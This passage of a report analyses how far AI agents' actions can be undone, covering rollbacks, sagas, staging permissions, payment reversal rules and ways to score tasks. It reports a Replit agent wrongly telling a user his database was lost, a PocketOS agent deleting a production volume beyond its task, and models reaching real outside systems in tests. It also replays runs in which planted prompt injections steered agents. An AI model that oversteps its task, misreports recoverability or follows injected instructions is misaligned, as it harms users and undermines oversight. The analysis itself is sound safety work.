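A rollback can also do harm inside the boundary if anyone else has used the system since the checkpoint. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small artificial files and databases. After an agent edited a file and another writer changed it, the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file.

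| Recovery method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit on the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Restored, 4 of 4 | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Later work erased, 4 of 4 |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Restored, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |
| Three-way merge | Restored, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later work kept, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |

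A three-way merge separates the agent's changes from everyone else's by comparing the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. It cannot determine the correct text when the agent and someone else changed the same line. In those cases, it left the current file unchanged.

In a more troubling case from the database tests, an agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This returned the database exactly to its original state but also deleted the new row. The undo succeeded by the formal definition of a reversible action, and a test that only compares the state before the action with the state after the undo would have passed it.

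A safer method restored single values. The researchers saved the old value before the agent changed it, and restored it only if the row still held what the agent had written, so any later change to the row was kept. The database's own rollback command could not undo the agent's change, because the tool had committed it before reporting back to the agent.

Undoing a Git commit worked in ordinary cases. When the commit completed a merge of two branches, undoing it restored the files but lost the markers that record a merge in progress. Without them, Git would not record the next commit as a merge. In another test, a colleague had added a commit after the agent's. The undo command removes the latest commit, so it took the colleague's commit off the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk but no longer part of the branch's history.

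Whether unsaved text could be recovered after closing a browser tab depended on the browser and on the editor in the page. In Chromium and Firefox, reopening the closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box. In Safari, the box came back empty. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting. If the page saved every change on the user's computer, the text survived in all three, even when the researchers opened the address again instead of reopening the closed tab.

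These tests show that each failure can happen, but not how often it does. The researchers chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery, and no test had two people writing at the same time. They also automated the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain all of the difference in results.

### Knowing whether a rollback exists

A rollback is useless if nobody knows it exists. The Replit agent, for example, told its user that his deleted database was lost, although the platform's checkpoints could restore it. According to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, the company then made the agent search the platform's documentation before answering questions about recovering data. That should help, but documentation can also be wrong, as customers of PocketOS's hosting provider found.

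An agent that wrongly expects a rollback may delete something it would otherwise have left alone, and one that wrongly believes rollback is impossible may lead its user to rebuild by hand what one click would restore. Anyone scoring reversibility should therefore test whether the system can be rolled back and ignore what the agent says about it.

The scorer also has to check that the sandbox is isolated from outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anyone who trusted that description when scoring the actions beforehand would have rated them all recoverable, but resetting the test machines could not have undone what happened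 on other people's systems. A sandbox's reversibility score depends on its isolation, so the score should lapse whenever someone changes the network settings.

### What a scorer should record

The scorer should first list the effects each tool can have and mark which ones the rollback restores, because a claim to have checkpoints is too little to support a score. For a coding agent, the list would include files, file permissions, running processes, local databases and every outside service the agent can reach. Such a list would show how AgentRewind treats secrets and permissions, which a label such as "workspace snapshot" would leave out.

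Restore time should run from the request for a restore until people can use the system again, including any wait for a support desk. DeltaBox restores a small sandbox on the same machine in 1.86 milliseconds, while the operator of DataTalks.Club waited 24 hours for his database. The record should also include how long the system keeps each checkpoint. DeltaBox discards checkpoints that its search program can no longer use, so one may be gone by the time a person discovers a mistake.

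The amount of data lost in a rollback depends on how often the system saves and how quickly someone notices the mistake. If it saves every hour and nobody notices for three hours, returning to the last good checkpoint discards three to four hours of work, including correct work by the agent and anyone else who used the system. Merging may recover some of it.

Finally, the record should include the date and conditions of the last restore test. Waghmare and Sufi recommend checking both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes are still there. The test should therefore include a change that another person makes after the agent's action. Until someone has run this test, the scorer should class the action as if no rollback existed.

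## Permissions that delay, stage or compensate an action

A rollback cannot recall an email that has left the sandbox. To limit the harm from such an action, an operator has to plan before it runs, either by delaying it until the rest of the work has succeeded or by setting up a second action that compensates for the first. Database designers developed both methods long before language-model agents existed.

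### Transactions

A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. Moving €100 between two accounts means subtracting it from one and adding it to the other, and a crash between those steps would make the money disappear. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) allows a transaction two outcomes. If it commits, all its changes last, even through later failures. If it aborts, none of them survive, and no other transaction ever sees them.

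Gray distinguishes changes to records, which the system can undo, from "real" actions, such as paying out cash, which it cannot. The rule in lecture slides on *The Transaction Concept* is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. After that, the only remedy is another transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction. For example, a firm that has underpaid someone pays the difference.

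An agent's task seldom fits inside one database transaction, partly because it takes too long. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out in *Sagas* (1987) that a long transaction holds database resources and delays shorter ones. If an agent locked an airline's seat records for an hour while it compared hotels, other customers would have to wait.

The work also involves several systems with different owners, and a database can undo only the writes to its own storage. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that one agent task may edit local files, insert rows into a database and call a web service, and that these systems each keep versions in their own way, if at all. Protocols can make separate systems commit together, but *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) notes that these protocols need more coordination and can leave participants blocked while the outcome is uncertain.

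### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting the long transaction into a chain of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step *T* commits as soon as it finishes and has a compensating transaction *C*. If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The failed step needs no compensation because it is itself a transaction and leaves no changes behind. Nothing stays locked between steps, but other people can see and act on the intermediate states. For example, another traveller may miss the last hotel room because the agent held it for ten minutes.

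Compensation may also fall short of restoring the earlier state. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray says that a new transaction can reverse the effects of the old one only as well as possible. A made-up business trip shows the difference:

| Step | Action | Compensation | What the customer cannot recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a flight for €300 | Cancel free of charge | Nothing |
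| 2 | Book a hotel for €200 | Cancel for a fee | €40 |
| 3 | Rent a car for €90 | Cancel free of charge | Nothing |
| 4 | Email the itinerary to a client | None | The client has read it |

Suppose no car is available. The agent cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the customer gets back €460 of the €500 paid. The saga has worked as designed, yet the customer has lost €40 and has no trip. If the agent had rented the car before booking the hotel, the same failure would have cost nothing. It therefore helps to start with the steps that are most likely to fail and leave the steps that are expensive to compensate until later. The email has to come last because no compensation exists for it.

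*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools, using a similar trip as an example. The software lets bookings through at once, with a cancellation ready for each, but holds emails, money transfers and physical actions. It notifies the agent that its email is queued and sends the email only when the whole transaction commits. If the transaction aborts, the software discards the email and cancels the bookings in reverse order. It reports a lost cancellation fee as "unresolved", so the operator can see that the undo was incomplete.

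The researchers tested Atomix on simulated customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of an injected fault in each tool call. With Atomix, GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind. With six alternatives, including an ordinary saga, it completed between 0% and 7%. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying the work did nearly as well, completing 16 of 30, but this method cannot unsend an email. In a separate email test, Atomix stopped all 500 messages that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

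Those email results assume that someone has labelled every tool correctly. Atomix also does not check whether an email is correct, so if every step succeeds but the itinerary is addressed to the wrong client, the transaction commits and the email goes out. Developers can write their own check to run before the commit. *Cordon* (2026) has such a check built in. It keeps external effects staged until it has validated the whole task, including what information each effect depends on and whether the agent had the authority for it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly lets a task commit only if it meets stated conditions.

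Staging does not suit every task. An agent negotiating a delivery date cannot hold its question to the supplier until the end, because it needs the answer to continue. When a transaction includes several emails, the first may go out and the second may fail. Mohammadi and colleagues call this a partial commit and say that no layer above the tools can prevent it.

### Undo in GoEX, SagaLLM and STRATUS

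In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how undo could reduce the need for approval. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code that will produce it. Their system therefore lets the agent act, shows the user the outcome and offers an undo. If an action cannot be undone, the system relies on "damage confinement", which limits what the agent can reach. A user might let an agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk that it sends a pizza to the wrong address but deny it access to a bank account.

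GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. It can hold the transaction open until the user approves the result, which makes the undo reliable but slows the database. Or it can commit at once and have the language model write a reverse command. Other users can then keep working, but the reverse command may be wrong, so GoEX first tries it on a small mock database.

For web services, the model proposes a reverse call the first time it uses an action, and the system records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. A single wrong reversal may be acceptable for a chat message but could be unacceptable for a production database. Developers can avoid this risk by restricting the agent to actions whose reversals they have supplied. The paper describes a prototype and does not measure how often its reversals succeed.

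SagaLLM applies the saga to several agents working together. In its travel design, a failed flight booking triggers the cancellation of the hotel and train. Chang and Geng's experiments instead used four scheduling problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, and nobody booked or cancelled anything with a real service. When a guest's flight was delayed by three hours, Claude 3.7 produced a new schedule that left the oven unattended, which the instructions prohibited. After a traffic alert, DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to an airport he had already reached in the original plan.

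SagaLLM addresses such errors by keeping a log of completed actions and constraints outside the model's context and having separate agents check each new plan. The paper compares the systems mostly in words and reports no success rate. It says that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but it also calls the plan from the model o1 feasible. The examples give good reason to record what an agent has already done, but they do not show how well compensation works. *POLAR* included a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensating actions, not validated against the original, in its customer-service tests. Average task reward rose in 7 of 18 combinations of model and domain.

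Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, provide stronger evidence for undo. Their system uses several agents to detect, diagnose and repair failures in cloud services without a person. Only the repair agent and the undo agent can change anything, and they never work at the same time. Before each repair, the system records the current state and calculates how badly the service is failing:

μ = *w*₁ · alerts + *w*₂ · broken service guarantees + *w*₃ · unhealthy machines

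The weights *w* are positive, and a total outage counts as infinitely bad. The repair agent then runs at most 20 commands. If μ ends no higher than it started, the repair commits. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises μ from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the upgrade commits. A faulty upgrade raises μ from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15.

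Chen and colleagues prove that, outside a running repair, μ never exceeds its value when the failure was first detected. The proof assumes that every undo is exact, and it allows μ to double during a repair. These intermediate values, which the paper calls hidden, are hidden only from the other agents, and customers still experience the worse service. μ also doesn't measure damage that sets off no alert, such as the loss of an old backup. STRATUS therefore rejects actions that have no undo or replaces them with recoverable ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that exact undo remains difficult for application data and outside services.

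With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 6 for the next-best agent. A version that made only one attempt solved 2. A version that could retry but not undo its changes solved 3, so most of the gain came from starting each new attempt from a clean state. The full system took about 13.5 minutes per problem on average, while the next-best agent took under four.

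On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50%), while the comparison agent's success rate was 9%. This result is weaker evidence about real repairs, because in eight of the problems STRATUS restarted the failing components and the simulated fault disappeared, whereas a real configuration error would usually persist after a restart. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4o, and a model that more often finds the right repair first would need to undo and retry less.

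### Permissions that change an action's class

STRATUS's treatment of file deletion shows how a permission can change the reversibility of an action before it runs. The agent asks for a deletion, and the system does something recoverable in its place. Operators can do the same for other kinds of action:

| Permission | The action without it | What remains with it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft instead of send | Irreversible disclosure | A draft that the user can delete | The agent has no other way to send |
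| Soft delete | Permanent loss | Restorable until the system purges the data | The agent cannot purge it early |
| Delayed execution | Irreversible once it runs | Cancellable during the delay | Someone checks before the delay ends |
| Spending budget | A payment that may be hard to recover | The same payment, with a capped loss | The cap covers total spending |
| Capture of the prior state | A permanent overwrite | Restorable from the saved copy | The copy is complete and no outsider has acted on the change |

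When an agent drafts a message for the user to send, the commit point, the moment after which the action cannot be undone, moves from the agent's tool call to the user's click. Sending is still just as irreversible, so the draft prevents errors only if the user reads it before clicking.

A spending budget differs from the other four because it limits severity without changing reversibility. The budget that Waghmare and Sufi allow for compensable calls has to cap total spending, because with only a €25 limit on each purchase, 40 purchases could still cost €1,000.

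Capture is the most demanding of these permissions to set up. Waghmare and Sufi require the operator to declare which state the system saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. The log entry for each call must point to the saved copy so that anyone who later needs to undo the call can find it. Their software checks these declarations, but the operator must still make the backup and restore it.

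### Bare and remaining reversibility

Every action under such a permission has two scores. Bare reversibility is how much people could undo if the agent used the tool with no permission in place, and remaining reversibility is how much they could undo with the permission applied. For an agent that emails customers, the bare score is R4 (irreversible) on Waghmare and Sufi's scale from R0 to R4. If the agent can only save private drafts, the remaining score is R1 (restorable), because the user can delete a draft before anyone outside has seen it.

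A task classification should record how reversible an action is without the permission's safeguards (the bare class) and with them (the remaining class). The decision about autonomy should depend on the remaining class, because autonomy risk depends on the setup in which the agent acts, and the permission is part of that setup. An organisation that used only the bare class would ask for approval before every draft and gain nothing from its safeguards.

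The bare class still matters because permissions can fail or be removed. Suppose a manager gives the drafting agent a send button to save time. If the record contains only "R1", the manager can't tell from it that the low class depended on the agent being unable to send. A record such as "R4, reduced to R1 while the agent can only draft" includes the condition, and the class should return to R4 when that condition ends. A catalogue of tasks for many organisations should list the bare class first, since each organisation will have different permissions.

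The remaining class should reflect only permissions that the agent cannot bypass. Nothing enforced PocketOS's instructions against destructive commands, so the volume deletion's remaining class was the same as its bare class. Soft delete in a dashboard also should not count if the agent can delete immediately through another interface.

### A replay of 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how an approval rule based on reversibility would compare with simpler rules. They calculated where each rule would have required a person's approval in 2,158 recorded runs of agents driven by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of the runs, the benchmark had planted malicious instructions for the agent to find, and the other 1,209 were benign.

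The planted attack succeeded in 47 runs. The researchers could link it to a particular action in 29 of these and left out the other 18. The table shows how many of the 29 harmful actions each rule would have paused, and how often it would have interrupted benign work.

| Rule | Harmful actions paused, of 29 | Approval requests in benign runs | Successful benign runs with no request, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
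| Ask before high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before any call that writes | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Reversibility guard, web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The reversibility guard requests approval before any call in R2 or above. Once the agent has read data, that includes web fetches, which the guard treats as possible disclosures. The guard paused 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule, all because of how it treats web fetches. Without this treatment, it paused 18, the same number as the read/write rule, and made only four fewer requests in benign runs.

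The replay therefore supports treating some web reads as possible disclosures, but it gives little support for the five classes. A read/write rule with the same precaution might have paused the same 11 actions, but the researchers did not test one. The classes probably made so little difference because the guard uses them only to decide whether to ask. Few of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry change something and still fall below R2, so this is close to asking before every write.

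The severity rule made 43% fewer approval requests than the guard but missed 20 of the 29 harmful actions. The guard would have asked about more than a fifth of all calls in benign runs, and 85% of the benign runs that originally succeeded would have stopped for approval at least once. The calculation did not include approved spending budgets, which could have removed some of these requests.

The researchers also simulated capture for 59 calls that added text to a file. Only 15 qualified, and simulated restoration worked for all of them. Capture removed 15 approval requests, but 14 of those were in runs where an attacker had planted instructions to steer the agent. Only one was in a benign run, so in this sample capture would have saved users almost no effort. The number of harmful actions paused stayed at 29.

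The replay did not measure live outcomes. A pause prevents harm only if the person then refuses, and nobody made that decision in the replay. The replay also counted later calls as recorded, although a refusal could have changed what the agent did next. The runs came from one model that is far behind those of late 2026, and a newer agent might fall for fewer attacks or take different actions. A live trial would have to measure how often people refuse harmful requests when most of the requests they see are harmless.

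## Messages, money, access and physical acts

What an agent's action touches is only a rough guide to whether the action can be reversed. A common rule of thumb counts edits to files and records as reversible, and payments and physical acts as irreversible. The rule is often right, as with an edit to a versioned document or the demolition of a wall. But if an agent posts a customer's diagnosis on a public web page, nobody can make the readers forget it, even though the act is entirely digital. And a warehouse robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can usually put it back.

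A better test of reversibility is whether the effect stays under the control of someone able and willing to restore the earlier state. Devvret Rishi of the software company Rubrik made a similar point, telling IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo. Rubrik sells a tool that rolls back agents' changes to files, databases, configurations and code. It relies on snapshots of systems that Rubrik already monitors, so it cannot undo effects outside them.

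This line nearly restates the definition, since an action that someone can and will undo is already more or less reversible. It is still useful because it makes the scorer ask who now controls the effect and what would make them reverse it.

The same article describes an agent that the consultant CJ Combs helped to deploy for a cleaning service. It reads job-completion forms and decides whether to update an old record or add a new one. A wrong update could overwrite a good record and distort later payouts. Combs added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake. The company can correct the error itself at that stage, but after an overpayment it would also need the recipient to return the money.

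### Disclosure

People who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted, which is why Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible (R4). The sender has less control as the audience grows. An administrator can delete an internal email from every colleague's mailbox, and the colleagues who have read it usually owe the company confidentiality. The company can only ask a client to delete an email, and it may not know whom to ask if the text is on a public page.

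Email programs with an "undo send" button hold a message for a few seconds before releasing it, and the button works only during that delay. As with an email that an agent has staged, the message can be cancelled only until it is delivered.

People cannot recall disclosed information, but they can sometimes make it less useful. A leaked password becomes useless once its owner changes it, and a leaked price list stops being sensitive once the company publishes it, but a leaked diagnosis or home address can remain harmful for decades. The scorer should therefore record how long the information will stay sensitive and whether anyone can make it useless. The information may also concern someone who never agreed to the use of an agent.

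### Access

Revoking access is usually quick, but it doesn't undo what has already been done with that access. Whoever held the credential may have copied data, created other accounts or sent messages in the owner's name. Even when a key can be replaced in minutes, finding out how someone used it can take weeks and depends on logs that may not exist.

A leaked credential should get the same class as the worst act it permits until the logs show that nobody used it. The scorer has to check what the credential permits, because a score based on the PocketOS token's intended purpose would have been far too low. Crane could have cancelled the token after the deletion, but that would not have restored the deleted rows.

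Agents can also remove access. If an agent changes a database password, every program that uses the old one stops working until someone supplies the new one. This takes minutes to fix if the agent stored the new password where an administrator can read it. If the agent instead deletes the only copy of an encryption key, the company still has the encrypted files but can never read them again.

### Payments

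Whether a payer recovers money depends mainly on who has to agree to the reversal, since the bank could easily change the account balance back in its database.

A card payment can be reversed without the merchant's agreement. The cardholder complains to their bank, which sends the disputed amount back through the merchant's bank, and the merchant can respond with evidence. Visa warns in its 2024 guidelines for merchants that a merchant can lose both the money and the goods. If the merchant's account is empty, the merchant's bank covers the loss. Time limits depend on the reason for the dispute. When a merchant goes bankrupt without delivering, Visa's *Updates and clarifications to dispute rule language* allows 120 calendar days from the last date the cardholder expected delivery.

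A payer cannot always reverse a bank transfer in euros. Under the European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025* (2024), the payer's bank can cancel a transfer by sending a recall before settlement, when the banks pay each other. After settlement, a recall is only a request for the recipient's bank to return the money. That bank may be able to debit the account at once, or it may need the recipient's permission, depending on national law and its contract with the recipient. It must refuse if the account is closed or holds too little money, and it must treat the recipient's silence as a refusal. The payer's bank can send only one recall for each transfer.

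Recalls cover only duplicate payments, technical errors and fraud. If the payer entered the wrong account number or amount, the money comes back only with the recipient's consent, and the payer's bank must warn the payer that a request to return it may fail. The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025) gives the same periods for standard and instant transfers.

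In the United States, nobody can cancel, reverse or recall an instant payment on the RTP network once it has been accepted, according to the network's operator, The Clearing House (2023), though the sender's bank may ask for the money back for any reason. Payments through FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, are also final, according to Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?*.

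Transfers on a public blockchain have no comparable rulebook and no bank that could debit the recipient. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency, as having no reversal or dispute process by default. Any right to a refund must come from a contract with the wallet or service.

| Payment | Who can bring the money back | Until when | Cost and limits |
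|---|---|---|---|
| Visa card | The cardholder's bank, through a dispute | Depends on the reason, such as 120 days after expected delivery if the merchant went bankrupt | The merchant may lose the money and the goods |
| Euro transfer, duplicate or technical error | The recipient's bank, sometimes only with the recipient's permission | 10 banking business days to send the recall | Possible fee, and no return from an empty account |
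| Euro transfer, fraud | The same | 13 months to send the recall | The same |
| Euro transfer, wrong account or amount | The recipient | 13 months to make the request | Possible fee, and the recipient can refuse |
| US instant payment (RTP) | The recipient, at the request of the sender's bank | No right to a reversal at any time | The recipient can refuse |
| Stablecoin transfer | Whoever holds the funds | No right to a reversal by default | Depends on any contract |

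The periods in the table are deadlines for requesting money back, but the time available to recover it may be much shorter. An instant transfer arrives within seconds, and a dishonest recipient can empty the account the same day, even though the payer has 13 months to request a refund.

### Settlement finality and refunds

Settlement is final when nobody can revoke or unwind the transfer, even if one of the banks later fails. For a euro transfer, settlement is the commit point, because the payer's bank can cancel the transfer before settlement but can only ask for the money back afterwards.

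Finality protects the person who receives the money. A seller paid this way can ship the goods without worrying that the buyer will take the money back. Card disputes protect the buyer because the payment can be reversed, but this makes it less reliable for the seller.

Money can be returned after final settlement, but only as a new payment. In the euro system, the return is a separate message that lists the original amount and the amount returned. The amount returned can be lower because the recipient's bank may deduct a fee, which may include a loss from currency conversion.

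Suppose an agent sends €2,000 to the wrong account. The company asks for it back the next day, and the recipient agrees just before the end of the 15 banking business days allowed for an answer. The company gets back €1,975 about three weeks after the payment, because a €25 fee is deducted. If it had to borrow in the meantime, it also paid interest. If a supplier decided to stop deliveries because an invoice went unpaid, even a full refund would not cancel that decision. Like the compensating step in a saga, a refund compensates for a payment without restoring the earlier state.

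Sometimes the payer gets the money back but someone else bears the loss. European law requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank then tries to recover the money through a recall, but may never succeed.

### Disputes over an agent's purchase

Payment law usually separates payments the customer authorised from payments somebody else made without permission. A payment made by an agent that misread its instructions doesn't fit neatly into either group.

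Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a legal analysis of US rules, finds that customers will often bear the loss when an agent makes a payment they did not intend. If a consumer gives an agent their bank account credentials, the law presumes the agent's transfers are authorised, even when the agent exceeds the consumer's intentions. The rule for credit cards arguably treats the agent's purchases as authorised too, but the cardholder can still dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. For business payments and wire transfers, a payment order generally binds the customer if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith. The analysis leaves open whether the customer can recover the loss from the company that provides the agent.

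Card companies have started to write rules for agents. Chargeflow reports that Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The provider may buy only within the cardholder's criteria, and must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. The rules create no separate dispute procedure for agents, and they contain no guidance on how a bank should apply the responsibility rule when a customer complains. Chargeflow sells dispute services to merchants, so it has a commercial reason to stress these gaps, although it cites the rules by number.

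On 14 April 2026, American Express announced that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's mistake. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US cards and registered agents. The agent must have sent American Express a customer-authenticated record of what the customer intended to buy, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. The record shows the error if a customer asks for shoes in size 42 and the agent orders size 24, but claims may fail if the intention was subjective, such as a request for a "really nice" pair.

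OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of US subscribers, prevents some errors by not letting the agent complete a payment on its own. According to Chargeflow, the user approves each purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. The approval covers a particular merchant, set of items, amount and delivery, and the user must approve the purchase again if a key detail changes. OpenAI does not decide or fund refunds unless the law requires it.

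Another problem is that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out. Mastercard's Agent Pay records what the buyer meant to buy, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol stores the user's consent with the purchase details. These records help establish whether the agent made a mistake, but neither system determines who pays for it.

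Agents are already making live payments while these questions remain open. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that in March 2026 Mastercard and Santander completed what they described as Europe's first such payment within a regulated banking framework. The UK Treasury's consultation on agentic payments closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no published response by 16 November.

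Until the rules are clearer, a scorer should not assume that card dispute rights cover an agent's misunderstanding. The merchant's return policy is a safer basis for the score, unless the payment scheme already covers agent errors and the purchase meets its conditions.

### Physical acts

Physical acts range from those that anyone can reset to those that cause permanent harm. A laboratory robot that moves small amounts of liquid could do all of the following in one afternoon:

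- It puts a plate in the wrong slot and later moves it back.
- It adds the wrong chemical to cells that the laboratory can grow again. The repeat takes two weeks and uses more materials.
- It uses up the last tissue sample from a patient who has died.

The second and third mistakes may involve the same movement of the robot's arm. They differ in whether another sample exists, and the robot's software may not have that information. A scorer who looks only at the command to move liquid will miss this difference, just as a scorer who looks only at a tool's name can miss whether it deletes a copy or the original.

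Whether an object can be put back also depends on who is nearby. A mobile robot that pushes a crate off a loading dock may be unable to lift it, but a worker with a forklift can return it to the dock. If the crate broke, its owner can replace it at a known cost. If it fell on someone's foot, the employer can pay for treatment and lost wages but cannot undo the pain or a lasting injury.

In infrastructure, resetting a switch may be easier than undoing the effects of an outage. If an agent opens a circuit breaker by mistake, an operator may be able to close it within a minute and return the electrical network to its earlier state. During a longer outage, refrigerated vaccines may spoil, and a patient who depends on a home ventilator may die. The recovery window ends when the first of these harms occurs, even if the breaker can still be closed afterward.

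Waghmare and Sufi classify all changes to physical state as R3, hard to recover. But the misplaced box could meet their three conditions for exact restoration, and so belong in R1, because the robot has recorded the old position, it can return the box without help, and no outsider has acted on the change.

An operator could reasonably treat physical acts as hard to reverse until someone has tested the reset and stated how close to the original state it must come. Nobody can save a copy of a laboratory and restore it, as they can with a sandbox, so each kind of mistake needs its own remedy. The acceptable error also depends on the setting. A box two millimetres from its old position is close enough for a warehouse, but the same error could ruin the alignment of a laser.

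### Scoring one act of each kind

The table applies the same questions to six made-up acts. The periods for the payment come from the European rules, while the other entries are illustrations that an operator would replace with its own figures.

| Act | Who can undo it | Recovery window | Cost | What remains afterwards | Third parties affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure:** posts a patient's record on a public page | Nobody, although the site owner can remove the page | Closes when the first outsider reads it | No payment can restore secrecy | Readers' knowledge and any copies | The patient |
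| **Access:** publishes a cloud access key | The key's owner can replace it | Closes when someone misuses the key | Minutes to replace it, perhaps weeks to check the logs | Everything done with the key | People whose data the key opens |
| **Money:** pays an invoice twice by euro transfer | The supplier, or its bank where the law allows | 10 banking business days to send a recall | A possible fee and up to 15 banking business days for an answer | Extra entries in both accounts and a period without the money | The supplier |
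| **Physical, can be reset:** puts a box on the wrong shelf | The robot or any worker | Closes when someone needs the box | A minute of work | Nothing of consequence | Anyone waiting for the box |
| **Physical, can be repaired:** spoils a batch of cells | The laboratory can grow another | Lasts while the laboratory has stock to grow from | Two weeks and new materials | A delay | Partners waiting for the results |
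| **Physical, permanent:** uses up a unique tissue sample | Nobody | Closes when the sample is gone | No payment can replace it | Lost information | The patient's family and other researchers |

Some recovery windows have a fixed length, while others end when somebody reads, uses or needs something. The second kind is harder to plan for. A leaked key, for example, may go unused for a year or be misused within a minute. A careful scorer would count such a window as closed from the start unless something prevents the event that would end it, such as a network rule that rejects the key when it is used from outside the company.

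When the recall window is fixed, the operator can calculate what share of mistakes it will catch in time. The deadline for recalling a duplicate payment is ten banking business days, or about 14 calendar days. If a company checks its agent's payments every 30 days and duplicates are equally likely on any day, it will find about 14 in 30 of them, or 47%, before the deadline. With weekly checks, it would find them all in time. The score should therefore include how often someone checks.

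The last column matters most when the operator loses little by undoing an action. If an agent buys the wrong goods by card and the cardholder wins a dispute, they get the full price back, but the merchant may lose both the payment and the goods. A score based only on the operator's costs would rate that purchase as almost free to undo.

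## Turning scores for single actions into a score for a task

Someone who lets an agent pay invoices unattended approves a whole task, which might involve reading fifty documents, updating a spreadsheet and making one transfer. Each action can have its own reversibility score, but the person approving the task needs to know what lasting effects the whole task might have. Different ways of combining the scores can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders.

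### Two tasks with the same error rate

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. Task A takes 200 steps to clean up internal records, and a clerk can exactly undo a mistake in any step with $5 worth of work. Task B has five steps. The first four gather and prepare data and cost nothing to redo. The last transfers $50,000, and if it goes wrong, nobody can get the money back.

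The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, for task A and 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5%, for task B. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × $5 = $10 for A and 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 for B. Task A usually needs a correction, but its expected loss is a fiftieth of B's.

| Measure | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst action the agent could take | Depends on what other tools it has | Irreversible |
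| Worst action it is expected to take | Reversible for $5 | Irreversible |
| Share of tools that only read or are reversible | 100%, if it has no others | 80%, with one tool per step |
| Number of irreversible steps | 0 | 1 |
| Position of the first irreversible step | None | Step 5 of 5 |
| Expected number of mistakes | 2 | 0.05 |
| Expected unrecoverable loss | $10 | $500 |

Counting mistakes makes A look 40 times worse than B. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) similarly adds the same penalty for every unreviewed error in its formula for the cost of running an agent. That works when all errors cost about the same to fix. Here it would lead an organisation to supervise the record clean-up but not the transfer.

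### The worst action

The most cautious approach is to score a task by the worst thing the agent could do. *L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, does this for single tools, rating each by the weakest undo available for any of its effects. The same rule would score a task by the worst-rated tool the agent can use, much as *POLAR* scores a recovery sequence by its weakest step. This approach doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes.

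But most tasks would get the same score. About 21% of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are irreversible, so an agent with ten tools drawn at random from it would have about a 91% chance of having at least one irreversible tool. Real toolsets are not random, but an agent that can send email or run arbitrary commands would get the lowest score whether it is correcting a typo or closing a bank account.

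Scoring the worst action the agent is expected to take avoids this, since an email tool no longer counts if the task doesn't call for email. But the scorer needs a plan or records of similar runs, and has to assume that the agent will stay within them. That assumption failed in the PocketOS incident, when an agent fixing a staging credential deleted a production volume, which nobody would have listed as an expected step.

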